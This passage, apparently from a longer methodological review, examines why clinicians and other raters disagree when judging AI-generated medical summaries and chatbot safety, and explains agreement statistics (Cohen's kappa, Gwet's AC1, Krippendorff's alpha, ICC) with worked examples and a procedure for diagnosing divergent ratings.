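The clinicians also said whether they would trust each summary for routine clinical use, a yes/no question without a rubric. At least one of the two raters distrusted 43 of the model's summaries, but both distrusted only nine. Among the physicians' summaries, 13 were distrusted by one rater and none by both. The pool contained four junior and four senior clinicians, but the team did not report agreement by seniority, so it is unclear whether experience explains the disagreements.

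### What counts as actionable

Evaluators can also disagree with the intended reader about what actionability requires, and the wording of a criterion can hide this disagreement. In *Evaluating large language models for lay summaries of radiology reports*, two radiology fellows rated 500 summaries written by five models from 2023 and 2024. They scored "actionable information" by rating, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed with the statement "The simplified version includes all relevant/actionable information present in the original impression."

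This is closer to completeness than to actionability as PEMAT measures it, because the evaluator compares two texts and doesn't judge whether a patient could follow the summary. No patients rated the summaries. A lay summary of the warfarin note that copied "repeat creatinine in one week" would pass even if the patient didn't know what creatinine was or whom to call.

Agreement was low even with this narrower definition. The intraclass correlation is 1 when two raters' scores rise and fall together exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. It ranged from −0.08 for GPT-4's summaries to 0.36 for Gemini 1.5 Flash's. For every model, agreement was slightly higher than on the statement about inaccurate information, perhaps because the original impression gave the fellows a list of content to look for.

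The fellows disagreed partly because one chose the scale's neutral midpoint more often than the other. Across all five statements, one fellow agreed and the other disagreed in only 213 of 2,500 pairs of ratings (8.5%).

### What harm evaluators fear

The fellows also rated how comfortable they would be giving each summary to patients without supervision. On average they judged 98% of GPT-4's summaries accurate, but both were comfortable releasing only 18% of them. Their median ratings for comfort were 5 and 3, compared with 5 and 4 for the statement about inaccurate information. The wider gap suggests that they differed in caution as well as in their use of the midpoint, though two people are too few to be sure.

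*Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) made harm a separate criterion for summaries by GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT. It covered physical and psychological harm, and unwanted changes in treatment, that could result from misinterpreting a summary. The experts saw possible harm in summaries that misinterpreted the evidence or left out important details, but they did not consider a wrong number of trials harmful, although it was a factual error. This judgment again depends on the reader, since that error could matter to a researcher updating the review.

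Ratings varied across the six medical fields in that study. Tang and colleagues suggest that experts may have interpreted the criteria differently and preferred to include different information. They did not test this, and some fields may have been harder to summarize. In the 2026 radiology study, agreement about harm was still little better than chance, with alphas from 0.05 to 0.12, but nearly all the ratings were at the lowest level.

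### Whether raters' backgrounds predict their ratings

Studies with two raters per summary can't reveal much about social norms. Research on chatbot safety, which also concerns what content is acceptable to whom, has used much larger panels. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 Americans of varied age and ethnicity rate the last chatbot reply in each of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke an unsafe answer. The team recorded a rater as judging a reply unsafe if the rater answered yes to any of 16 questions on topics such as harmful content, bias and misinformation.

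Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor work, such as working implausibly fast or giving every conversation the same label. Just over 60% of the remaining ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". The majority of raters disagreed with in-house safety experts on 34% of the conversations. In most of these, the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe". The team acknowledges that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from errors and poor task design.

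Later studies found that raters' backgrounds do predict their ratings, but weakly. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), ethnicity mattered only in combination with other factors, such as gender or the severity of the harm. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an alpha of only 0.24 for the 350 conversations, which had the weakest link between demographics and ratings of the five datasets it compares.

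*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) is the broadest analysis, covering eight safety datasets. Some raters are generally more likely than others to call content unsafe. Demographic traits such as age, gender and ethnicity explained about 5% of those differences on average. Cultural region explained a similar share, and in six of the eight datasets it improved predictions that already accounted for demographics.

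*PluriHarms* (2026) measured psychological traits as well as demographic ones. Together, they explained about 2% of the total variation in harm ratings, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Most of the variation came from differences between the prompts. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites earlier work on eight other datasets, which found that age, gender, income, education and politics explained only a limited part of the variation between annotators.

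Small average effects can still change the verdict on particular items. Saakyan and colleagues divided raters into four broad cultural groups and looked for items that exactly one group would probably judge unsafe. A panel without that group would have passed these items, which made up roughly 10% of items in most of the datasets they could test, or about 3% with a stricter threshold. But for most items, a rater's background predicts their rating poorly. Differences in values could still explain some disagreement, because people of the same age, ethnicity and country can hold different values.

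### Vague rubrics or different values

There is good evidence that unclear instructions contribute to the disagreement. A skeptic could go further and argue that values have little to do with it, because the rubrics were vague and the clinicians uncalibrated, and that a precise rubric with proper training would remove most of it. But lack of training can't be a sufficient cause, since the same uncalibrated radiologists who barely agreed on correctness reached an agreement of 0.67 on conciseness.

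*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used each rater's labels in the DICES dataset to infer simple rules that the rater seemed to follow, then compared these with rules inferred from the experts' labels. Some raters had marked conversations unsafe because the user behaved badly, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others rejected replies that changed the subject instead of refusing, or that asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The instructions didn't make clear whether such replies were acceptable.

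Clearer instructions could correct the raters who judged the user. A rule about changing the subject is harder to write, because someone has to decide whether that is a good enough response. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, an ambiguous policy is often hard to distinguish from a difference in values. They also found differences between groups. For example, college-educated raters objected to a reply that suggested tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice, while raters with less education accepted it. However, their analysis used all 123 raters, including 19 whose work the DICES team had rejected, and some of the apparent misreadings may come from those 19.

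Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) provide a larger test in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, which analyzes 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's answer to a health question met a given criterion. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences between criteria explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, which suggests that a few vague criteria were not the main cause. Physicians disagreed somewhat more about criteria with more value-laden wording, but this explained only about 1% of the variation. Physicians also differed little in overall strictness, with the physician's identity accounting for just 2.4% of the variation in verdicts.

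Missing information had a clearer effect. In a separate exercise, physicians had marked some questions as ambiguous or lacking context. The disagreement rate was 28.0% for these questions, compared with 13.2% where physicians had noted no uncertainty. Where the only uncertainty was medical, the rate was almost the same as with none, at 13.4%. These categories explained only about 3% of the variation, however, and most of the disagreement remains unexplained.

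These results don't show whether evaluators disagree because rubrics are vague or because their values differ. A comparison between criteria can't detect vagueness that all 34 of them share, and a physician's values may affect their grades on certain kinds of case without making them stricter overall. No physician graded the same case twice, so some of the unexplained disagreement could also come from individual physicians grading inconsistently. A more direct test would have the same people rate the same summaries with a vague rubric and then a precise one, which none of these studies did.

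Evaluators of summaries also lack information when the rubric doesn't name the reader. If it specified "the patient, at home, without the full note", evaluators who had pictured different readers of the warfarin summary would probably agree more. They could still disagree about how much certainty to accept in a sentence about a drug the hospital stopped because of bleeding. A rule to fail any wording that might lead the patient to restart the drug early could settle that too, but only because whoever wrote the rule had already decided how cautious to be.

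## Measuring agreement and what the numbers hide

Studies usually reduce evaluators' disagreement to a single coefficient, such as kappa or alpha. The same 100 pairs of ratings can give 0.29 with one coefficient and 0.91 with another, so a reader who doesn't know how each one works can't tell whether two studies found different levels of agreement or only used different formulas.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

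Suppose two evaluators judge whether a source supports each of 100 summary sentences, and each evaluator rejects six. That is about the rate of unfaithful sentences that Ding and colleagues found for GPT-5.

| | Second evaluator: supported | Second evaluator: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluator: supported | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| First evaluator: unsupported | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

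Percent agreement is the share of sentences that received the same verdict from both:

p<sub>a</sub> = (90 + 2) / 100 = 0.92

That looks high, but two people who each accepted 94 sentences at random, without opening the source, would also agree on most of them. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. Two such people would both accept a given sentence with probability 0.94 × 0.94 and both reject it with probability 0.06 × 0.06, so their expected agreement is

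p<sub>e</sub> = 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887

Kappa is the agreement the evaluators reached beyond this level, as a share of the most they could have reached:

κ = (p<sub>a</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>) = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29

Statisticians dispute whether p<sub>e</sub> should be called "chance agreement". AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* objects that the formula gives a probability of agreement only if the two sets of ratings are independent, which they aren't when two people rate the same sentence. One can reply that kappa uses independence only as a baseline, without assuming that anyone rated that way. On that reading, a kappa of 0.29 means that the pair agreed somewhat more often than two people guessing at the same rates would, not that they guessed on any particular sentence.

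### The effect of prevalence

Suppose the same two people judge 100 sentences from a much worse system. They both accept 46 and both reject 46. On the other 8, each again accepts 4 that the other rejects. Percent agreement is still 92%, but expected agreement falls to 0.5 and kappa rises to 0.84. Kappa rises only because unsupported sentences are more common.

Researchers often call this the kappa paradox and treat the low value as an artifact. But the two tables do differ in something that matters to anyone looking for errors. The agreement specific to one category shows it. If *a* is the number of sentences both evaluators put in the category, and *b* and *c* are the numbers only one of them put there, then

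specific agreement = 2a / (2a + b + c)

For "unsupported", the first table gives 4 / (4 + 4 + 4), or 33%, and the second gives 92%. In the first table, both evaluators reject only a third of the sentences that at least one of them rejects. For "supported", specific agreement in the first table is 96%. The evaluators agree that most sentences are supported but mostly disagree about which ones aren't, and neither kappa nor percent agreement shows both facts.

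Kappa is also unstable when errors are rare. With the same eight disagreements, kappa would have been 0.39 if the two evaluators had agreed on three unsupported sentences instead of two, and 0.16 if they had agreed on only one. Measuring agreement about errors therefore requires a sample with many errors, which random sampling from a good model may not supply. Choosing difficult cases on purpose, as Bao and colleagues did for *FaithBench*, solves this problem, but the resulting kappa may not hold for ordinary cases.

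This affects rules that require a minimum kappa. The hospital procedure in QUEST, for instance, gives 0.7 as a possible threshold for ending retraining. The evaluators in this example would meet that threshold on the bad system's summaries but not on the good system's, although they disagreed about eight sentences in each set.

### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as a coefficient that doesn't fall when one category dominates. It has the same form as kappa but a different expected agreement. If π is the average share of sentences the two evaluators accepted, here 0.94, then

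p<sub>e</sub> = 2π(1 − π) = 0.113

AC1 = (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113) = 0.91

The formula assumes that evaluators are certain about some items and guess at random on the others, so only the guesses can produce agreement by chance. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* calls this "occasional guessing" and considers it more realistic than Cohen's baseline, but it also argues that Gwet's formula gives a biased estimate of how much evaluators guess. Gwet took a lopsided distribution of ratings as a sign that evaluators rarely guessed, which is why p<sub>e</sub> is so small here.

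The guessing model treats guesses as coin flips, which match half the time, so the eight disagreements in the table above imply about 16 guessed sentences. On average, both evaluators would guess "unsupported" on four of those. The table has only two sentences that both marked "unsupported", so luck could account for every error they agreed on, even though AC1 is 0.91.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, note that 2π(1 − π) is also the probability that two independent raters with the same rate of positive ratings would disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, and it rises as one category becomes more common, whereas kappa falls. AC1 can be high even when the ratings are unrelated. If two evaluators each rejected a random 6% of sentences, the expected kappa would be 0 and AC1 would be about 0.87. In a more extreme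 example from Vach and Gerke, two raters each rate 90% of items positively and never both rate the same item negatively. They agree on 80% of items, the least possible at those rates, yet AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) recommends AC1 after finding that kappa was low even when agreement was good. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether the researchers had randomized individuals or whole communities, and all three agreed on 84% of the trials. Kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88, which is much closer to what most people would expect from 84% agreement. However, the evaluators found four, zero and six community trials. Kappa was low because they didn't agree on which few trials had randomized communities, and someone relying on AC1 alone would miss that one evaluator never found any.

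AC1 is reasonable for describing how often labels match, but it's a poor measure of whether evaluators find the same rare errors. Kappa and AC1 are nearly equal when the categories are about equally common. In AgreeStat's worked example, two raters use both categories about equally often and agree on 75 of 100 subjects, giving a kappa of 0.51 and an AC1 of 0.50. The two measures differ more when ratings are lopsided, as with the correctness scores in the Dutch hospital evaluation, which used AC2, the version of AC1 for ordered scales.

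### Krippendorff's alpha for ordered scales

The kappa defined above treats every disagreement as equally bad, which is unsuitable for a five-point scale, where a 4 and a 5 are closer than a 1 and a 5. Krippendorff's alpha takes distance into account. It also works with any number of evaluators, and with items that some of them skipped:

α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>

D<sub>o</sub> is the average distance between ratings of the same summary, and D<sub>e</sub> is the average distance between any two ratings in the whole set. Alpha is 0 when ratings of the same summary are, on average, as far apart as ratings of different summaries.

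The researcher has to choose what distance means. For unordered labels, it is 0 if two ratings match and 1 if they don't. For a scale with equal steps, it is the squared difference between the scores. For an ordinal scale, where only the order is meaningful, the distance depends on how many ratings lie between the two points. If n<sub>v</sub> is the number of times evaluators used point *v*, the distance from *v* up to *w* is

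d(v, w) = (n<sub>v</sub> + … + n<sub>w</sub> − (n<sub>v</sub> + n<sub>w</sub>) / 2)²

Suppose two evaluators rate five summaries for actionability. One gives 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1, and the other gives 4, 4, 5, 2 and 2, so they never differ by more than a point. Alpha is 0.23 if the scores are treated as unordered labels, 0.74 if they are treated as ordinal, and 0.85 if the steps between them are treated as equal. All three values are correct, so a published alpha for a Likert scale means little unless the study also reports how it measured the distance between scores. For two evaluators and a yes/no question, alpha is close to kappa, and in the table of 100 sentences both are 0.29.

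### One rater or the average of many

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) starts from the reasons ratings vary. *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* writes the most common version as

x<sub>ij</sub> = μ + s<sub>i</sub> + r<sub>j</sub> + e<sub>ij</sub>

where μ is the overall mean, s is how far item *i* lies above or below it, r is how generous evaluator *j* is in general, and e is everything else. The ICC for a single evaluator is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between items:

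ICC<sub>1</sub> = σ²<sub>s</sub> / (σ²<sub>s</sub> + σ²<sub>r</sub> + σ²<sub>e</sub>)

If a study averages the ratings of *k* evaluators, their individual habits and errors partly cancel out, and the reliability of the average is

ICC<sub>k</sub> = σ²<sub>s</sub> / (σ²<sub>s</sub> + (σ²<sub>r</sub> + σ²<sub>e</sub>) / k)

The Spearman–Brown formula converts one into the other:

ICC<sub>k</sub> = k × ICC<sub>1</sub> / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC<sub>1</sub>)

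Some versions leave out σ²<sub>r</sub>, so they measure consistency and ignore differences in how strict the evaluators are. An error that all the evaluators share counts as part of s, so no version can detect it.

*Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses* reports both forms. Three dentists rated 132 answers that four chatbots wrote in February 2026 to dental patients' questions.

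| Criterion | One dentist | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Global quality | 0.152 | 0.349 |
| Clinical accuracy | 0.240 | 0.486 |
| Understandability (PEMAT) | 0.368 | 0.636 |
| Actionability (PEMAT) | 0.449 | 0.709 |

The dentists agreed most on the two criteria with itemized checklists, possibly because of the checklists. But the confidence intervals are very wide. The one for the average actionability score runs from −0.066 to 0.883.

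With enough evaluators, almost any level of individual agreement produces a reliable average. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, 265 people rated six items for accuracy, and the ICC was 0.31 for one rater and 0.99 for the average of all of them. The 0.99 means that another large group would probably produce nearly the same averages. A hospital that plans to have one clinician check each summary needs the single-rater figure, which shows how little one person's rating can be trusted.

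The ICC also depends on how much the items differ, since σ²<sub>s</sub> is in the numerator. In *Optimizing Small Local Language Models for Culturally Competent Mental Health Counseling*, psychiatrists rated counseling responses for cultural appropriateness. The ICC of their average rating was 0.575 for a locally adapted Korean model and 0.211 for GPT-4o. The study suggests that the psychiatrists recognized appropriateness more consistently in the local model's responses. But GPT-4o's ICC could also be low because its responses were all about equally appropriate, even if the psychiatrists rated both models with the same care. Publishing the variances separately would help readers tell these explanations apart.

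### Thirty-one clinicians in Ghent

Studies of clinical summaries seldom have more than a few evaluators per item. An exception is *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026), part of the FRAIT (Framework and Implementation of AI Tools) project at Ghent University Hospital, in which 31 clinicians rated the same 30 summaries. They were 16 hospital specialists, 13 general practitioners and two other health professionals, from three hospitals and two associations of general practitioners.

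A physician prepared the 30 Dutch discharge letters by altering the records of deceased patients to prevent identification, and a senior physician checked that the letters still made medical sense. GPT-4o then summarized each letter with the same prompt. The clinicians had a manual, a demonstration and a question session, and they answered 96 questions about each summary. Sixty-one covered layout, such as whether a requested section was present, and 33 covered content. Clinicians who rejected the content had to say whether information was missing, irrelevant or hallucinated. The last two questions were an overall score from 1 (very bad) to 4 (very good) and an open comment.

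The clinicians answered yes to 88% of the layout questions and 78% of the content questions, and nearly 70% of the overall scores were good or very good. Missing information was the most common complaint. Overall scores rose with the share of content a clinician had accepted, but were not significantly linked to layout.

On a typical content question, 26 of the 31 clinicians (84%) gave the same answer, compared with 97% for layout. Agreement on content was lowest in the medication section, at 69%, partly because the GPT-4o prompt included the instruction to "show temporary medication" without defining the phrase. Clinicians understood it differently, so they disagreed about what belonged in the summary even when the model had made no mistake.

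The medication section also had the highest hallucination rate, at 7.8%, but most of these cases were about whether a drug had been started, stopped or changed, and few involved a wrong drug. In one letter, vitamin D was on the admission list but not the discharge list, and GPT-4o labeled it "unchanged". Some clinicians called this a hallucination because the discharge list didn't include it. Others didn't, perhaps because they assumed that whoever wrote the list hadn't thought a vitamin needed repeating. Under a strict definition of faithfulness, the clinicians who rejected "unchanged" have the stronger case, because the letter doesn't show whether the patient should keep taking vitamin D.

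The published coefficients seem to contradict each other. Kappa for pairs of clinicians ranged from 0.07 to 0.56, with a median of 0.36, while the ICC for the same yes/no questions was 0.945. For content alone, the ICC was 0.908, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two evaluators, was only 0.221 when different reasons for a "no" were treated as separate answers. The ICC for the overall score was 0.776.

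### Whether prevalence explains the Ghent results

Deschepper attributes much of the gap to prevalence. Nearly all the layout answers were "yes", which lowers kappa and, according to the paper, raises the ICC. The team measured this imbalance by subtracting the smaller share of answers from the larger, so 0 means an even split and 1 means every answer was the same. This index was 0.768 for layout and 0.550 for content.

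A simpler explanation is that the kappas measure the reliability of a single clinician's ratings and the ICCs that of the average of all 31. The article's methods section doesn't specify which form of ICC the team used, but the published numbers are strong evidence that they used the average-rating form. Fleiss' kappa for accepting a content item, as opposed to rejecting it for any reason, was 0.240 (95% confidence interval 0.223 to 0.257). For yes/no ratings, this kappa nearly equals a single-rater ICC. The Spearman–Brown formula converts it to a reliability of 0.907 (0.899 to 0.915) for the average of 31 raters. The published content ICC is almost identical, at 0.908 (0.899 to 0.916).

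Running the formula in the other direction gives single-rater values, which do not appear in the paper:

| Ratings | Published ICC | ICC for one clinician (calculated here) | Published kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| All yes/no questions | 0.945 | 0.36 | 0.36 (median of pairs) |
| Layout | 0.961 | 0.44 | not given |
| Content | 0.908 | 0.24 | 0.24 (accepted or rejected) |
| Overall score | 0.776 | 0.10 | not given |

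The single-rater ICC for all the yes/no questions is the same as the median kappa, which removes most of the conflict. Prevalence is a poor explanation for the gap. If it were the main reason for low individual agreement, agreement should be worse for layout, where the answers are more lopsided, but it is better. Prevalence may still have lowered the layout value somewhat.

The overall scores also need a different interpretation from Deschepper's, which is that the clinicians "share similar global impressions" while differing on details. If the ICC of 0.776 is also the reliability of 31 people's average score, the reliability of an individual clinician's overall score was only about 0.10 (0.06 to 0.18, from the published interval). The clinicians' impressions could still have been similar. All 30 summaries came from the same model and prompt, and if they were about equally good, the clinicians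 had few real differences to detect. But the result isn't evidence that they agreed more about overall quality than about details.

The kappas imply that when one clinician rejected a piece of content, another clinician picked at random had about a 41% chance of rejecting it too, compared with 23% for content in general. When one marked a hallucination, another had about a 26% chance of marking it too, against a base rate of 3%. So the clinicians were detecting something real, but a single reviewer would often miss or excuse what a colleague flagged. By the Spearman–Brown formula, average content ratings would need about 13 such clinicians to reach a reliability of 0.8, and average overall scores would need about 36.

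### What words such as "moderate" are worth

Many studies translate a coefficient into a verbal label. On the most popular scale, by Landis and Koch, a kappa of up to 0.20 is slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged that these boundaries were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide.

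Other researchers have drawn the boundaries elsewhere. The Ghent median of 0.36 is "fair" to Landis and Koch, but "minimal" on the scale that van Doorn, Stassen and colleagues (2021) used for agreement between physicians. *The assessment of ChatGPT‐4's performance compared to expert's consensus* credits Landis with a "moderate" band from 0.21 to 0.60, which would include 0.36. Deschepper's own abstract calls the agreement moderate, but the results section calls it generally low. Labels for ICCs are also inconsistent. A value of 0.704 counts as "good" in the counseling study, while 0.709 is "moderate" in the study of dental chatbots.

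Even when the boundaries between labels are fixed, a research team can change the label by choosing a different coefficient. In *A critical appraisal of guidelines and recommendations*, four reviewers' ratings show "substantial" agreement for one reviewer (0.73) and "almost perfect" agreement for their average (0.91). *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* applies Landis and Koch's labels to both coefficients, so one pair of raters has "moderate" agreement by kappa (0.565) and "substantial" agreement by AC1 (0.757). Vach and Gerke reject this practice because AC1 tends to be higher than kappa on the same ratings, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same warning. Switching from kappa to AC1 would change the label for the two evaluators in the table of 100 sentences from "fair" to "almost perfect".

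Verbal labels for agreement scores add no information to the number, and they hide the choices behind it. A fixed threshold can still be useful if a team sets it in advance, based on how serious a mistake would be. Social scientists who use alpha often require at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and accept values down to 0.667 for tentative ones, but these thresholds are too lenient where a wrong conclusion could hurt someone.

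### What a study should report

Under the *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement*, researchers should describe the measuring instrument, the population of subjects and the population of raters. For ratings of summaries, that means reporting the rubric, the kind of summary and the evaluators' jobs. The number of evaluators per summary also matters, because a study with 31 evaluators may have had only two rate each one.

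For yes/no labels, the table of counts is the most useful thing to publish, because readers can calculate any coefficient from it. If there are too many evaluators for a simple table, the share of items in each category and the agreement specific to errors give most of the same information. For ordered scales, a study should state the distance used in alpha. For an ICC, it should state whether differences in evaluators' strictness count as disagreement and whether the value is for one evaluator or an average, and preferably give both. Every coefficient needs a confidence interval. If the evaluators discussed their ratings, the study should report the agreement from before the discussion.

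The dental chatbot study meets most of these requirements. It gives the ICC formulas, both forms of the coefficient, and their intervals, and it warns that the low agreement weakens its ranking of the chatbots even where the differences are statistically significant. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), in which seven trained physicians rated 779 clinical summaries, used both the ICC and alpha, so readers don't have to rely on a single definition of agreement.

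Teams also need to keep the individual ratings and the reasons for them, because an agreement coefficient doesn't show which sentences people disagreed about. The Ghent clinicians were supposed to mark the exact text behind every "no" on content, but many didn't follow the instructions, and the team could not analyze their explanations systematically.

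## Reviewing divergent ratings and finding their cause

To find out why evaluators disagree, a careful team freezes their independent ratings, picks out those that diverge, and asks each evaluator for a reason and supporting evidence. It then assigns a cause to the disagreement, addresses it, and has the evaluators rate again. The remedy depends on the cause. A correction is enough if one evaluator misread a date, but if two evaluators pictured different readers, changing one rating to match the other would hide a fault in the rubric.

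### Freezing the ratings and choosing a threshold

Freezing the ratings means saving an uneditable copy before any evaluator sees another's scores. Without that copy, the team can't later measure how far the independent ratings agreed. In *LOOMSUM*, Zhou, You and colleagues (2026) kept independent scoring separate from discussion when they evaluated summaries of financial reports. Three annotators independently scored claims from the summaries from 1 (unsupported) to 5 (fully supported). If one gave a 1 and another a 5, all three discussed the claim and agreed on a consensus score, which the team used in its later analysis. But the team calculated alpha from the scores before discussion: 0.595 for claims about numbers, 0.479 for analytical statements and 0.532 for the links between the two.

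Ratings counted as divergent only if they were four points apart, the largest possible gap on a five-point scale, so gaps of two or three points stayed in the data without discussion. The annotators' highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart on 24% of the numerical claims, 25% of the analytical ones and 19% of the links. When the three scores didn't all match, the highest and lowest were at least two points apart more than three quarters of the time, so the annotators probably disagreed about whether the evidence supported a claim at all, rather than about small differences in how well it did.

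Before seeing the ratings, a team should decide how far apart two ratings must be to warrant review. Otherwise, it may choose a threshold that produces a convenient number of disputes. With yes/no labels, any difference warrants review. On a five-point scale, a two-point gap is a reasonable starting threshold, but a one-point gap also warrants review if only one of the ratings is high enough for the team to release the summary.

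### Collecting reasons and evidence

Reasons are most useful when evaluators write them at the same time as the rating. An evaluator who is asked for a reason after learning of a disagreement may defend the rating instead of explaining it. In their study of meeting summaries, Sood and colleagues required a one-line reason for every label and did not let the two annotators confer. An annotator who was torn between labels had to choose the one they would defend and write "borderline" in the reason. This records doubt without adding a third label that people may apply inconsistently.

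The guidelines also settled some common disputes in advance. A transcript with "around 25 euros" doesn't support "exactly 25 euros", although one with "25 euros" does support "around 25 euros". A proposal doesn't support a claim that the meeting decided something. By the same logic, "warfarin will be restarted" is unsupported if restarting it was only proposed. These rules probably contributed to the annotators' kappa of about 0.8, but both annotators had them, so the study couldn't measure their effect. The two still chose different labels for 8% to 9% of the items.

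Evaluators should also mark the source passage behind each rating, or the closest one if they find no support. The Ghent clinicians often skipped this step, so the rating form should require it. A reviewer can then see whether two people read the same passage differently or looked at different passages.

### Telling the causes apart

| Cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The evaluator rereads the item without seeing other ratings, and withdraws the first rating | Correct the rating and record the slip |
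| Missed evidence | The evaluator changes the rating after seeing a passage they had not marked | Correct the rating, and allow more time or make the source easier to search |
| Unclear rubric | Evaluators agree on what the texts mean but apply different rules, and they converge once the team writes a rule | Write the rule and re-rate every item it affects |
| Ambiguous source or summary | Each evaluator can point to wording that permits their reading, and accepts that the other reading is possible | Ask the source's author, or record both readings |
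| Different assumed reader | Evaluators name different readers when asked, and converge when the team names one | Name the reader, or collect a rating for each reader |
| Difference in strictness | One evaluator scores lower by a similar amount on many items but ranks them in the same order | Calibrate with shared examples, or adjust the scores statistically |
| Difference in values | Evaluators still differ with the same evidence, rule and reader, and each gives the same rating again later | Keep both ratings, or have someone with authority decide |

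The first tests take little effort, and a team should run them before it attributes a dispute to values, because it can identify a difference in values only by ruling out the other causes. If it skips them, it may treat a plain mistake as a legitimate point of view. The opposite error is to keep adding rules until nobody can disagree, even where two different ratings are both reasonable.

An unclear rubric and an ambiguous source are particularly hard to tell apart. In *MAPLE* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026), two annotators picked out the sentences in 20 abstracts of melanoma trials that were relevant to each of 16 topics. Kappa averaged 0.80 and was at least 0.93 for simple topics such as funding, but it was only 0.44 for the comparator, the treatment against which a trial tests a new one. Chu and colleagues attribute the low value to the difficulty of the task, not to annotator error,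 because trials of combined therapies don't always make clear which group of patients is the comparison group.

That explanation is plausible because, if one group receives drugs A and B and the other receives A alone, a sentence about A could concern either group. But the team could write a rule for such sentences, such as always counting them for both groups. If the annotators then agreed on new abstracts, the rubric would have been at least part of the problem. The team could also compare kappa for combined-therapy and single-drug trials, although 20 abstracts are too few to divide. Dermatologists resolved the clinical ambiguities that the main annotator flagged, but they couldn't resolve any that the annotator didn't notice.

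### The warfarin ratings

The pharmacist (A) gave the warfarin summary 1 for factuality, 2 for actionability and 2 for appropriateness. The hospital physician (B) gave it 4, 4 and 5, and the nurse (C) gave it 3 on all three criteria. If the threshold for review is a gap of at least two points between the highest and lowest scores, all three criteria need review.

| Disagreement | Difference in their reasons | Likely cause | Next step |
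|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality: A (1) and B (4) | Both noticed "will be restarted", but B treated it as slightly firm wording | Unclear rubric | Add a rule that an open question reported as a decision fails |
| Factuality: C (3) and the others | C judged the two sentences separately and chose a score in between | Unclear rubric | State how one wrong sentence affects the whole score |
| Actionability: A (2) and B (4) | A wanted a named test and a deadline, while B assumed that a doctor would know which test to order | Assumed reader, perhaps missed evidence | Name the reader, and ask B to find the one-week deadline in the note |
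| Actionability: C (3) and the others | C gave credit for the warfarin date, although the plan for that date is wrong | Unclear rubric | State whether a wrong instruction can earn credit |
| Appropriateness: B (5) and C (3) | B pictured colleagues, and C pictured a patient at home | Assumed reader | Name the reader |
| Appropriateness: A (2) and B (5) | A objected to the certainty about a risky drug, and B did not | Assumed reader or values | Name the reader, then check whether they still differ |
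| Appropriateness: A (2) and C (3) | A objected to the certainty, and C to the vocabulary | Separate objections behind similar scores | Read the reasons even though the gap is below the threshold |

None of the nine ratings looks like a slip, since each score fits its reason. A may be a stricter rater than B, since A gave the lowest score on every criterion and B the highest, but one summary isn't enough to tell. If A scored about two points below B on 20 more summaries of varied quality, strictness would be a good explanation. If the gap appeared only when a summary overstated certainty, A and B would be weighing that fault differently. A also marked the summary down for overconfidence under two criteria, so the rubric should state whether one fault can count twice.

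Suppose the team adds the rule about open questions, decides that one wrong sentence fails the whole summary, and names the patient as the reader. All three evaluators should now give factuality a 1. For appropriateness, B might come down only to 4, reasoning that the clinic will clear up any confusion on 14 March. A might stay at 2, because the patient could still restart the drug too early. A and B would then have the same evidence, rule and reader, and would differ only in how much risk they accept.

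### Repeating a rating

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, describe similar causes statistically. In simplified form, evaluator *j*'s rating of item *i* on occasion *t* is

x<sub>ijt</sub> = q<sub>i</sub> + d<sub>i</sub> + r<sub>j</sub> + v<sub>ij</sub> + e<sub>ijt</sub>

Here q is the quality being rated, and d is the error that a difficult or ambiguous item causes in all evaluators. r is the evaluator's general tendency, such as strictness, and v is the evaluator's stable view of that particular item. e varies from one occasion to the next, for example with tiredness.

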